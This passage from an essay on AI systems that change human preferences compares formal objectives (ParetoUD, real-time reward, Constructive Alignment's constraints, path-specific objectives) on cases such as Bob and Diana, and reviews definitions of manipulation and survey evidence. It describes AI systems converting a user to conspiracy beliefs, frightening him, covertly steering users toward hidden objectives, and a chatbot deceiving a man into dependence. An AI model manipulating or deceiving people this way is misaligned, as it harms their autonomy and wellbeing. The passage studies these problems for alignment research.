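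Natural Bob, by contrast, doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. If his M for being influenced is −50, each act of influence lowers his total by 160 instead of 110. Inaction remains the only policy he accepts, so ParetoUD rules out influencing him.

The two cases now differ in structure, so Claim 1, which relied on their being identical, no longer applies. If nudging Diana and leaving Bob alone are the right answers, a general objective that names neither person can get both right.

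A critic could rebuild the argument with a different pair. A lonely man might find conspiracy videos unpleasant but long to believe them, because believers have a busy social life. His scores and his M could be the same as Diana's. But to restore Claim 1, the critic would have to insist that the AI should refuse him even though he wants to change. Many people would insist on this because the videos are false, but that reason comes from outside his preferences.

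The extra term also lets Charlie object to being made anxious about dehydration, which he couldn't do before. Calm Charlie prefers two units of water to one by only a single point, so he now vetoes the plan if his M for becoming anxious is below −1 per step. Derek's case hardly changes, because his ambitious self may not object to becoming the unhappy poet.

The first of two practical difficulties in measuring M is double counting. Carroll and colleagues suggest that natural Bob's reward function may implicitly include how he feels about being a happy conspiracy theorist. If tired Diana's −100 for a nudge likewise includes her view of the change, adding M counts that view twice. If she scored only the annoyance of the nudge, the full score for a nudge is m − 100. A designer would have to ask Diana about the annoyance and the change separately, and she may not be able to keep them apart.

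The designer also has to decide whether M rewards being a certain self or becoming one. The formula above rewards every step that ends with Diana energised. Suppose instead that she assigned m only to changes from tired to energised. Constant nudging would then earn m only once, so she would accept it only if m were at least 110H. If m were above 110, she would most prefer a policy in which the AI repeatedly energised her and let her become tired again, earning m each time she was energised. That doesn't seem to be what anyone means by wanting to be more energetic.

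### When the selves disagree about the change

The extension works for Diana because her selves have compatible views of her change. The table shows how the result varies with M. The middle columns show how much each nudge or act of influence changes a self's total, compared with inaction.

| Case | Change in the starting self's total | Change in the other self's total | Policy under ParetoUD |
|---|---|---|---|
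| Diana: m = 150, k = 0 | +40 | +200 | Constant nudging |
| Diana: m = 50, k = 0 | −60 | +200 | Inaction |
| Diana: m = 150, k = −250 | +40 | −50 | Inaction |
| Bob: M is −50 for natural Bob and +50 for influenced Bob | −160 | +250 | Inaction |

In the second row, tired Diana wishes she were more energetic, but not enough to put up with nudges. In the third row, Diana longs for energy when she is tired but dislikes being so driven once she has it, so each self would rather she were the other one. Bob's selves disagree in the opposite way, since each wants him to stay as he is.

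The designer must again decide whose view counts, and the disagreement is now partly about M. The designer could add a third level by asking each Diana what attitude she would like to have towards her own energy. They may disagree about that too, and nothing in the formalism makes agreement more likely at the third level than at the second.

Adding M doesn't tell the designer which objective to use, either. Under real-time reward, it makes Bob's case worse, because influenced Bob likes being a conspiracy theorist and his satisfaction with himself now counts as one more reason to make him one. With the values in the last row, constant influence yields −150 at the first step, when natural Bob is present, and 150 at each later step. The total is 150H − 300, against 10H for inaction. The AI still converts Bob when the horizon is three steps or longer, and each further step now adds 140 to the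 advantage of doing so, up from 90.

### Whether higher-order preferences have authority

The view also assumes that what people want to want should override what they want. Gary Watson challenged this in *Free Agency* (1975), a reply to Frankfurt. He pointed out that second-order desires are still desires. If someone can be indifferent about which first-order desire wins, they can also be indifferent about which second-order desire wins. Calling a desire "higher" doesn't explain why it represents the person better than their other desires do.

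Watson's objection applies to Diana. On the couch, she wishes to be energetic and also wishes to be left alone. Her wish to be energetic may come from a considered view of her health, but it may also come from years of looking at advertisements for gym clothes.

Higher-order preferences can also be worse than the desires they oppose. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery and blames his own weakness for not turning Jim in. An AI that acted on Huck's view of who he ought to be would help him overcome his sympathy for Jim.

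Appealing to third-order desires doesn't answer Watson, because the same question arises about them. Frankfurt anticipated this regress of levels in 1971 and replied that a person can identify decisively with a desire, and that this commitment leaves no further question to ask at any higher level. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he compared this to checking a sum. Someone who has checked it and is confident that more checking would give the same answer can stop without being arbitrary.

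This is a reasonable account of how one person can settle their own mind. It helps less with two selves, because both may have finished reflecting and settled on different answers. Natural Bob can be wholeheartedly against the videos while influenced Bob is wholeheartedly for them.

Frankfurt's levels of desire give the designer little reason to distrust influenced Bob's answer. In a 1975 paper on free action, Frankfurt held that a person who identifies with the desires behind his actions is responsible for those actions, however he came to identify with them. By that reasoning, if the AI has thoroughly converted Bob, his new preferences are as much his own as the old ones were.

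Watson's own solution was to distinguish what people desire from what they value, meaning what they judge to be good. In his view, people deciding what to do usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they would like to be moved by. This explains why Diana's judgment about her health might deserve more respect than her mood. But a judgment can be mistaken, so Watson's solution leads back towards asking what is really good for her.

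George had a more practical answer to the regress. According to Carroll and colleagues, he argued that most preference changes are first-order, and that even when second-order preferences change, one can still assess the person's welfare as long as the two levels don't change together. Suppose advertising makes a man want cigarettes, but he still wishes he didn't want them. His second-order preference hasn't changed, so we can use it to judge the change in his first-order preference.

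The extended model shows how strong that preference must be. Suppose the videos change Bob's taste but not his views about himself, so that both of his selves assign −50 to his being influenced. Influenced Bob then assigns 100 − 50 = 50 to each act of influence and −100 to each inaction, so he wants more videos. He prefers inaction only if his M is below −200. Bob's two selves can therefore agree completely about which self he should be and still disagree about what the AI should do.

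A designer could avoid this by always giving second-order preferences priority, but Franklin and colleagues advise against it because they think a weak second-order preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. That seems right for someone who loves football and vaguely wishes he liked opera. It also means the designer has to know how much the preferences at each level matter to the person, as well as what they are.

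### Influencing what people want to become

George's answer fails when the AI changes both levels at once, which could easily happen. A video that persuades Bob of a conspiracy may also persuade him that people who doubt it are sheep. He then wants the videos and is proud to be someone who wants them.

A designer could record Bob's meta-preferences before the AI starts and use only those. This would stop the AI from changing the standard, but it would favor Bob's initial self over his later selves and bring back reward lock-in. Suppose an eighteen-year-old with a new religious faith tells her assistant that she would give anything never to lose it. The assistant would then have a reason to keep her away from doubts when she is thirty, even if she welcomed them by then.

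Asking people about their meta-preferences can also change those preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly construct their preferences when asked for them. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Their apparent preferences also depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or price them. Questions about becoming a different person are presumably at least as sensitive to wording, since few people have ready answers.

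In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Douglas Bernheim and colleagues (2019) give one account of where such answers come from. They model people who choose the preferences they expect will make them best off, within the limits of their open-mindedness. The more open-minded people are, the more weight they give to how they would judge life with the new preferences, relative to how they judge it now. Carroll and colleagues point out that this describes how people change. They know of no test of it, and they think its implications for how people ought to decide are unclear.

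If the model is right, M depends on how someone already weighs their present self against their future ones, so it isn't an independent source of guidance. A sufficiently open-minded Bob would choose to become a conspiracy theorist, because influenced Bob gets 100 from each step he likes and natural Bob gets only 10. An AI could then change Bob's meta-preferences by making him more open-minded, without mentioning a conspiracy.

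Letting the selves rate their own changes therefore resolves the dilemma for people like the Diana in the table's first row, whose selves both accept the change once M is included. For Bob, and for the Diana who dislikes her own energy, we still have to choose whose meta-preferences to count and how much weight to give them.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran's proposal uses meta-preferences differently. They think that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want and that designers should govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They start from three claims:

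- **Preferences are layered.** Short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values coexist and can conflict.
- **Preferences are dynamic.** They change with age, circumstances, passing states such as hunger, and people's own choices.
- **Preferences are constructed through interaction.** People form them partly by using tools and media and by dealing with one another.

Kanwal and Tran's model resembles a DR-MDP but divides the situation into more parts. Each step has a world state x, a preference state θ with several layers, and a separate belief state b. The model also separates the AI's action from the "interaction structure", meaning how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. The AI's policy determines the action, and designers and institutions determine the structure.

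The AI's goal is to increase R*(τ), the person's true experienced well-being over the trajectory τ, which includes objective parts of human flourishing as well as preference satisfaction. R* is an outside standard, and Kanwal and Tran accept that the AI can only estimate it. Because the AI could raise its estimate by changing the person, they add five constraints on its policies.

**Inner coherence** limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. Kanwal and Tran's example is someone who takes on more work to support their family and ends up neglecting them. Let D_coh measure how much the layers disagree at a given time. One could calculate it by comparing the actions each layer would favour. The constraint is Σ γ^t D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε, where s_t combines the state of the world with the person's beliefs, γ gives later conflicts less weight, and ε is the amount of conflict the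 designer will tolerate.

**Reflective endorsement** limits regret. The person in their final preference state θ_T looks back over the whole trajectory τ. D_refl(τ; θ_T) is high if they think a readily available alternative would have been better, and it must stay below a second tolerance.

**Bounded influence** limits how far the AI moves someone's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy. The gap between the person's expected preference state and the baseline one must stay below a maximum at every step, and the sum of the gaps must stay within a budget B. The baseline depends on the setting. It might be minimal intervention for some systems, and Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor for educational ones.

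**Epistemic integrity** forbids the AI from making people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences. The expected error in each such belief at the next step must be no greater than its error now. Kanwal and Tran found in earlier research that students' educational preferences can rest on mistaken folk theories, and that correcting the theories changes the preferences. The constraint does not cover moral disagreements.

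**Empowerment under uncertainty** is a principle with no formula. The less sure the AI is about what someone wants, the more it should favour policies that preserve their ability to shape their own future, including their ability to change their beliefs and preferences later.

The table shows how the constraints apply to permanently converting Bob and to nudging Diana at every step. Kanwal and Tran don't discuss either case, so the verdicts rest on one reading of their definitions.

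| Constraint | Converting Bob | Nudging Diana |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Allowed if his new beliefs suit his other commitments | Allowed if exercise suits her other commitments |
| Reflective endorsement | Allowed, since influenced Bob approves | Allowed, since energised Diana approves |
| Bounded influence | Depends on the limits | Depends on the limits |
| Epistemic integrity | Forbidden, since the videos mislead him | Allowed |
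| Empowerment | Probably forbidden if he becomes hard to reach | Probably allowed |

Epistemic integrity separates the cases most clearly, by using the truth as an outside standard. It wouldn't help with Derek, who has no relevant false belief. Bounded influence can't separate Bob from Diana if their preferences shift by the same amount, because it limits how far preferences shift, whatever the direction.

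The formula for bounded influence also has two flaws. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit to restrict how fast a person changes, but it restricts how far the person is from the baseline at each step. It would allow a sudden change up to the limit and forbid even a very slow drift beyond it. The second flaw is that the formula compares average preference states. If an AI tossed a coin to decide which political extreme to push someone to, the average could stay in the middle and the measured influence would be zero. Constrained real-time reward would detect this because it compares the whole distribution of selves.

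### Limits that the person did not set

Kanwal and Tran call their five constraints "meta-preferences", a term they credit to Franklin and colleagues, who use it to mean people's preferences about their own preferences. Kanwal and Tran's constraints are instead rules about which policies an AI may use. Designers choose the rules, the tolerances and the baseline, and the framework doesn't require anyone to ask Diana whether she wants to change.

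The difference affects what the AI does. Suppose tired Diana would love to be energetic and her energised self agrees. If the designer sets a small influence budget, the AI still has to leave her on the couch. Inner coherence could be just as unwelcome to a novelist who thinks her conflicting loyalties are the most interesting thing about her. She may not want an AI to help her resolve them.

Franklin and colleagues also blur the distinction between what people prefer and what they should prefer when they discuss how preferences change. They treat published guidance on behaviour change as a source of preference-change preferences and conclude that people have strong reason to prefer methods that don't manipulate them. This is sensible advice about what people should prefer, but someone might not mind being manipulated into giving up smoking.

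Fixed limits have an advantage over personal ones because an AI can't talk anyone out of them. Societies have rules about consent and fraud for similar reasons, and people can't waive some of them. So the five constraints may be good rules, but they don't show that people's own preferences about change settle the matter.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their constraints are one possible set and reflect normative choices, and they leave the tolerances and baselines open. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, since protecting the person's agency may then require the AI to intervene. A designer has to recognise such cases before choosing the baseline.

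People could set some of the limits themselves. A user might choose a large influence budget for a language tutor and a small one for a news feed. The constraints would then be closer to meta-preferences in the original sense, but the designer would have to decide whether users could change a budget after the AI had begun to influence them.

### Judging from the final self

Reflective endorsement is the constraint closest to the idea that people should approve of how they change. Kanwal and Tran introduce it because people may later regret an action that satisfies them now. But they measure approval from the final preference state, so the final self does the judging, as it does under final reward.

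Bob's case illustrates the result. Suppose his regret, D_refl, is the highest total his final self could have given any run minus the total it gives the actual run. (Kanwal and Tran leave the measure open.) If the AI influences Bob at every step, influenced Bob gives the run 100H, the highest total possible, so his regret is zero. If the AI never influences him, natural Bob gives the run 10H, the highest total he can give, so his regret is also zero.

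Now suppose the AI influences Bob at every step except the last. Natural Bob then returns and scores the run at 10 − 100(H − 1). That is 110(H − 1) below his best, a regret of 990 over ten steps. Reflective endorsement therefore allows a conversion that lasts to the end of the run but forbids one that wears off before then. An AI that had started to convert Bob could satisfy the constraint by continuing to influence him through the last step.

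Derek's case poses a different problem. Reflective endorsement would allow the same plan as final reward, in which the AI stops encouraging him just before the end, because his ambitious self then returns and is content with all those miserable years.

In Kanwal and Tran's defence, they use endorsement as a limit, not the goal, so the AI gains nothing by raising approval beyond the required level. Their other constraints can also block a bad plan that the final self likes. Epistemic integrity protects Bob, and a good estimate of R* would count Derek's misery while he was feeling it, but neither result depends on the final self's approval.

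Kanwal and Tran chose a single final time for simplicity and mention judging over a longer window as an alternative. But if the AI converted Bob early, most of his selves in that window would already be influenced. A stricter test would require approval both before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues attribute a similar condition to Pettigrew's work on nudges and regard unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of it. Under the stricter test, natural Bob could refuse his conversion in advance. Tired Diana could also refuse her nudge, unless she wanted to be energetic enough to put up with it.

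## The view that only some kinds of influence are objectionable

Asking Bob and Diana whether they approve of a change leaves out how the AI caused it. A teacher and a swindler both change what someone believes and wants, but many people would object to the swindler even if his victim ended up happy.

On this view, the dilemma comes from the third premise, that all influence counts the same. A designer who treats teaching and deceiving alike has to permit both or forbid both, so any objective will seem either reckless or useless. If the designer could forbid only deception and similar methods, the AI could nudge Diana and still leave Bob alone.

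### A definition that includes accidents

Carroll and colleagues say that a policy π influences the person if P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | no action), where ξ^θ is the sequence of selves in a run. The definition doesn't depend on the AI's methods, its aims or the size of the effect. By this definition, an AI influences someone if it raises their chance of taking up chess from 10% to 11%, or if it keeps them the same when they would otherwise have changed.

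Carroll and colleagues' notion of an incentive for influence also covers side effects. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to behave as randomly as possible. Its best policy ignores the person, but if random behaviour happens to change that person, the goal still counts as creating an incentive for influence.

Tom Everitt and others earlier used a narrower idea, the instrumental control incentive. An agent has one over some part of the world if controlling that part would help it get more reward. The random AI has no such incentive over the person. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, connect this idea to intention. They prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because they doubt that side effects are reliably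 harmless.

### Which objectives depend on the definition

Of the eight objectives, only constrained real-time reward includes the definition in its formula. Natural-shifts reward and ParetoUD also use the no-action baseline, but neither penalises influence as such. The other five use no baseline. Rejecting the third premise therefore directly repairs only constrained real-time reward.

The obvious repair is to have the AI maximise real-time reward over L, the set of all policies that avoid illegitimate influence. Suppose misleading videos are illegitimate and open reminders to exercise are legitimate. The AI then leaves Bob alone. Over a horizon of H steps, nudging Diana at every step earns 100H − 200 and inaction earns 10H, so the AI nudges her if H is at least 3. Bob and Diana still have the same scores, but Claim 1 no longer applies, because L depends on facts about videos and reminders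 that the original structure left out.

However, L only rules policies out, so even a designer with a perfect test for legitimacy needs an objective to rank those that remain. An AI that maximizes real-time reward can still act against the wishes of two selves who both want it to do nothing, if one self scores everything higher than the other does. If the AI changes the person's preferences through honest conversation, its policy stays in L even though both selves object.

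### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

The designer also needs the test for objectionable influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four elements that a definition of manipulation might include.

The first is incentive, which an AI has if changing someone raises its reward during training. For example, a recommender system may get more clicks from users whose tastes have become predictable. But a system may never learn to exploit an incentive, and a system with random initial settings could, with a tiny probability, manipulate people without any incentive to do so.

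Requiring intent is meant to separate systematic manipulation from accidents. Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute intent to a system if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind. One proposal they discuss, by Henry Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause that result, and benefited from it. Checking foresight requires access to the system's model of the world, which is hard to get from a language model. Without an intent requirement, however, a system that tries actions at random while learning could count as manipulative for something covert and harmful that it did once and never repeated.

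Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the AI is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully agree to it, and coercion if people know about it and don't agree. The nudges Diana gets don't fit this scheme well. She knows what the trainer is doing and doesn't want it, so the nudges would count as coercion. But under another definition they cite, coercion leaves someone only one acceptable choice, and a reminder on Diana's phone leaves all her options open.

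Covertness is also hard to measure. Users may misunderstand how a system works, and asking whether it changed them can prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. For example, a channel could lie to its viewers after announcing that it aims to convert them.

The last element is harm. One definition compares how people fare with how they would have fared without the AI's action. This again requires a baseline, and someone has to decide what counts as faring better.

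Despite these problems, Carroll, Chan and colleagues reject the cautious proposal to treat all intentional influence as manipulation. A system that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises is supposed to change what the pupil believes, and it would be useless if it didn't. People can also consent to influence, for instance by asking a recommender system to get them to study more mathematics.

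Under a more recent definition, from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an AI manipulates a user if it covertly steers their beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from them. This would probably include a recommender system that feeds Bob conspiracy theories to keep him watching, but not a trainer that openly tries to get Diana to exercise. It would not cover the channel that announces its aim.

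### How the person came to want it

Other criteria concern how the person changes. Nora Ammann, in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), argues that people's values can change legitimately or illegitimately and that AI systems increasingly affect these changes. She wants these systems neither to cause illegitimate changes nor to prevent legitimate ones. An AI that maximises initial reward may prevent legitimate changes by locking in someone's preferences.

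Ammann proposes to judge a change by how much self-determination it involves, but this doesn't settle every case. Alice freely told her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and she may have been just as free when she later asked for some. Whatever the assistant does, it overrides one of her decisions.

Philosophers of autonomy have tried to describe the right kind of history in more detail. John Christman proposed in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention to it. The person must also be minimally rational and free from self-deception and influences that suppress reflection.

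Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) includes a case that seems to show why history matters. Ann is an extremely hard-working philosopher. Beth is equally talented but less driven, so their dean has her brainwashed into having Ann's values. Beth now has the same desires as Ann and, on reflection, endorses them just as fully. Mele holds that Beth is not autonomous with respect to these values, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life. Frankfurt would disagree, since Beth identifies with them. If Mele is right, influenced Bob's enthusiasm for his new beliefs doesn't show that they are his own.

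Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) concerns people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox who decides that the grapes out of his reach are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, meaning that they change to fit the available options without the person's control. (Von Weizsäcker uses the same word for a different pattern.) The Overcooked robot that blocks the plates until its partner learns to like onions seems to exploit a similar process. Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning partly by whether the old preference would return if the old options did, since what people learn from experience tends to last.

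These tests don't easily separate Bob from Diana. Both return to their earlier selves when the AI stops, so neither change looks like lasting learning. Natural Bob and tired Diana both object to what the AI does, so both would presumably resist it under Christman's test. Mele's test is more promising because false videos may bypass Bob's judgment, while Diana can think about an open reminder and ignore it. But this difference occurs within a single step, and a DR-MDP records only the self at the beginning and end of each step.

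A recommender system that changes preferences gradually makes Christman's first condition even less useful. If it leads Bob from ordinary news to conspiracy theories in small steps that he welcomes, he never resists. The verdict then depends on whether the videos kept him from reflecting, which is hard to tell from his viewing history.

### Ignoring some causal routes

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a formal way to stop an AI from benefiting from certain kinds of influence. They divide the state of the world into a robust part S and a delicate part Z. Something is delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily cause harm. Political beliefs are one of their examples.

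The AI chooses an action as follows:

1. It predicts how Z would develop after a default action ā.
2. For each candidate action a, it predicts how S would respond to a if Z developed as in step 1.
3. It takes the action with the highest return in this partly imaginary world.

Up to a constant, action a scores U(a, Z_ā), where Z_ā is the delicate state that would have followed the default action ā. Since a cannot affect Z_ā, no causal path runs from the AI's action through the delicate state to its reward. The AI therefore has no instrumental control incentive over that state.

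Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate, the agent scores each plan as though the person stayed on the path. The short path then looks worthless, so the agent takes the long one.

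In another test, the agent acted at random a tenth of the time. If it pushed the person by accident, it then took the short path. An assistant built this way could adjust to a user's new tastes without having a reason to create them.

For a person with changing preferences, the simplest version treats the whole self as delicate. This resembles initial reward if the designer freezes the self at its current state, and natural-shifts reward if the designer predicts how the self would develop without the AI. It therefore has the same problem as both with Derek, whose unhappiness is a side effect of the poetry his ambitious self wants.

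Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They tested the method in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. Treating preferences as delicate slowed their drift without much loss of accuracy but didn't stop the drift. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. Carroll and colleagues cite this result to justify counting side effects as influence.

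In practice, designers generally can't measure these path-specific effects by experiment when the AI acts over several steps, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to draw a causal diagram that separates, say, beliefs from preferences.

### Frightening Charlie or informing him

The method becomes more useful if the designer treats only part of a person's mind as delicate. Carroll and colleagues' example of Charlie is a good test. He wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for, and the AI can frighten him into aiming higher. His score combines his disappointment at missing his target with a penalty for worrying.

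Suppose the AI has one more option, which is not in the paper. It can truthfully tell Charlie that he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. He then calmly aims for three in order to drink two, and is content with two. The table covers ten days and compares this option with frightening him into aiming for three. In every case, he drinks one unit on the first day.

| | Do nothing | Frighten him | Inform him |
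|---|---|---|---|
| Units a day from day two | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Initial reward | −10 | −1 | −1 |
| Real-time reward | −10 | −46 | −1 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Constrained real-time reward rules out both the honest advice and the frightening advice. Under initial reward, the two are equally good, because calm Charlie scores only the water. ParetoUD can't distinguish them either, because none of Charlie's selves can score the change in Charlie.

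Information does score higher under real-time reward, but only because worry is unpleasant. Suppose the AI instead told him a cheerful lie, such as that people who aim for three units live to a hundred. If believing it added one point to each of the last nine days, the lie would score 8 and the truth −1.

The formalism already allows an objective U to penalise a lie even if the lie and the truth lead to the same amount of water, because U scores whole trajectories, which include the AI's actions. Calm Charlie could also give a low score to being frightened. But if the designer describes both the lie and the truth as just "send Charlie a message about water", U can't distinguish them by the action alone.

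A fixed penalty for each illegitimate act may be too weak. Under real-time reward, a penalty of 90 protects natural Bob because the AI has to keep influencing him, and the penalty cancels the gain from each further act. But if one act permanently produced a self who gave higher scores, the gain would outweigh any fixed penalty over a long enough horizon, as in Theorem 1. Excluding illegitimate acts, as L does, avoids this problem.

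Some criteria for objectionable influence apply to the state or the policy rather than to actions. Whether Charlie knows what the AI is doing can be part of the state. Intent is harder to include because one test for it is whether the AI would have acted differently if its actions had had different effects. A record of one run can't show this, so a rule about intent has to apply to the policy.

A path-specific objective is another solution. The designer can treat Charlie's worry as delicate and his knowledge as robust, and use the score Charlie would give the water if he were calm. The AI then predicts the effect of frightening him as though he stayed calm, so frightening him scores no higher than doing nothing. Informing him still scores −1, so the AI informs him.

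But some messages both inform and frighten. A truthful account of kidney failure, with photographs, might teach Charlie what he needs to know and also terrify him. The AI would get full credit for informing him and would ignore the terror, so it would have no reason either to frighten him or to choose gentler words.

### Selves that only illegitimate influence could produce

A designer could also use legitimacy to decide which selves have a say. Suppose ParetoUD gives a veto only to selves that can arise without illegitimate influence. Influenced Bob then loses his veto if misleading videos are the only way to produce him. That leaves only Natural Bob, who wants constant inaction, so the case is no longer normatively ambiguous.

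The AI's behaviour doesn't change, though, because natural Bob's veto already led ParetoUD to recommend inaction.

The change matters more for the pupil whom a tutor could bully into hating all teaching. Only bullying could make her object to all teaching, so that objection no longer rules out ordinary lessons. The same applies to the technique that could make Taylor want to stay stuck. An AI's new powers to do harm would no longer reduce the help it is allowed to give, at least if the harm is illegitimate.

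Limiting the veto doesn't help Diana, because her tired self existed before the AI did anything and still refuses. It doesn't protect Charlie either, because frightened Charlie loses his veto but calm Charlie still approves of a policy that gets him to drink two units. To protect Charlie, the designer has to forbid the AI from frightening him.

The rule can also exclude victims' objections. Suppose a companion chatbot has deceived a man into depending on it, and he now wants fewer messages. His earlier self enjoyed the messages and would continue them. If only legitimate selves have a veto, his present wish doesn't count. One repair is to let an illegitimately produced self object only to policies that create or maintain it. The man could then object to the messages, and the bullied pupil could object to bullying but not to lessons.

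Identifying these selves raises another difficulty. Bob's brother might sincerely but mistakenly persuade him of the same theories while the AI does nothing. If this leads to the same cognitive state, influenced Bob can arise without illegitimate influence from the AI, and he gets his veto back. To prevent this, the designer would have to include history in θ to distinguish the Bob whom his brother persuaded from the Bob whom the AI misled. The two Bobs would want the same things, as Ann and Beth do, but only the one persuaded by his brother would have a veto.

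The test would be too strict if it applied to everyone's history. Nobody chose their upbringing, and some of it bypassed their judgment, so no self would qualify for a veto.

### Selective truths and unlabelled routes

Even familiar kinds of influence can be hard to classify. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about recent crashes. The statements may all be true, but the speaker has chosen them to mislead you about the risk. A rule against false statements would miss this. The limit on false beliefs in Kanwal and Tran's framework might catch it, if someone could measure how your estimate of the risk had changed.

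A rule against bypassing rational thought might forbid too many emotional appeals. It might rule out any story that moves its readers, as well as graphic pictures of the effects of smoking. Smokers may learn nothing new from such pictures, but the pictures don't seem clearly manipulative. Making organ donation the default works partly through inertia, and people disagree about whether that is a harmless nudge or a way of bypassing their judgment.

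An optimiser may also find methods that nobody thought to forbid. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes research by Sabour and others in which chatbots with hidden objectives could steer users toward harmful decisions without being told which tactics to use. Carroll, Chan and colleagues raise the more basic worry that an AI may represent the world in concepts unlike ours, so even a researcher who can inspect the system may not recognise a plan that changes someone's mind.

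Attempts to remove one kind of influence can allow another. Recommender companies have considered optimising for longer-term results, partly to reduce clickbait. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that this would let systems influence users slowly, which is harder to detect.

The designer can respond to these problems by forbidding unfamiliar methods until someone has examined them, but this brings back some of the excessive caution of constrained real-time reward. Consent makes some of that caution unnecessary. If Diana signed up for reminders and can cancel them, the trainer has a better justification for sending them than a recommender system that she never asked to improve her habits. Making systems more transparent also helps, whether or not the definition includes covertness.

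### Whether the criterion is another value judgment

A critic can accept all of this and still say that the designer has only replaced one choice with another. Farquhar and colleagues admit that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical decision. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that choosing a baseline also involves a hidden judgment, because people's views might become more polarised without the recommender system. They also report that market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States but not in the United Kingdom, so legal systems draw the line in different places.

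This is a fair criticism, but choosing between methods of influence may be easier than choosing between selves. A hedonist and someone who values achievement disagree about Derek's life, but both can agree that a recommender system shouldn't lie to Bob. People with different ideas of a good life already live under shared rules against fraud. The designer can use such rules where they exist, even if the rules leave many cases open.

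Another argument is that legitimacy affects welfare directly. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) revises the central economic theorem that, under certain conditions, competitive markets leave no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. The usual version takes people's preferences as given. Perrier writes welfare as W(x, r, s), where x is a person's consumption, r is their autonomy-related rights, and s is the surrounding institutions, including the rules on manipulation. In his view, satisfying a preference that someone else induced is not equivalent to satisfying one that the person formed.

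If that is right, influenced Bob's 100 points per step are worth less than they appear. Perrier doesn't say how much less, but the AI's behavior depends on it. Suppose the designer uses real-time reward and counts only a fraction α of influenced Bob's scores. Constant influence then earns −100 + 100α(H − 1), while inaction earns 10H. If α is a half, the AI converts Bob when the horizon is at least four steps, and if α is a fifth, when it is at least thirteen. Only if α is a tenth or less does the AI leave him alone at every horizon. A modest discount for illegitimate influence would therefore raise the minimum horizon at which the AI converts Bob, but wouldn't prevent conversion at longer horizons.

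Perrier's theory doesn't determine the rules on manipulation either. It compares outcomes under fixed institutions and protected rights, and Perrier notes that an outcome that is efficient under one set of institutions may be inferior under another. Before outcomes can be compared, someone has to decide which protections people should have.

Even complete agreement on those protections would not settle Derek's case. Suppose the AI encourages him openly, tells him nothing false or misleading, and warns him that he will probably hate being a poet. He understands this and goes ahead, as his ambition implied he would. No criterion of legitimacy gives the AI a clear reason to stop, but Derek still ends up miserable as a poet. The designer still has to decide whether the AI should serve his current desire to write or his later wish that he hadn't.

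## Evidence on whether people endorse how AI has changed them

Carroll and colleagues assume that Derek will hate being a poet and that influenced Bob will love his videos. How real people react is a question of fact, and two of the views discussed so far depend on the answer. The first lets a person's earlier and later selves rate their own changes, which settles a case only if those selves agree about how the AI may change them. The second, real-time reward, adds up each self's scores as that self gives them, and is much easier to defend if people's approval at the time matches what they think later.

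### What people say in advance

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, studied what people ask of AI systems in their own words by re-analysing 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Respondents had to imagine giving an AI language model its core principles and describe, in two to five sentences, how it should and shouldn't behave. The answers averaged 40 words.

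One researcher coded every answer against a list of about fifty values, marking each value mentioned as wanted, unwanted or mixed. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers. The two agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model also coded the answers, and the first researcher saw its results before doing the full coding.

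Respondents opposed influence more often than anything else on the list. Of the 1,500 respondents, 265 (18%) didn't want the AI to be "influential", 12 did, and 5 had mixed views. Many of the 265 wanted the AI to leave decisions to them.

The 18% could be too high or too low as an estimate of how many people object to influence. The researchers used the same code for complaints about biased models, so the figure includes people who only wanted less left-wing or right-wing bias. But 81% of respondents didn't mention the subject, and some of them might have objected if asked, since a short answer records only what came to mind first.

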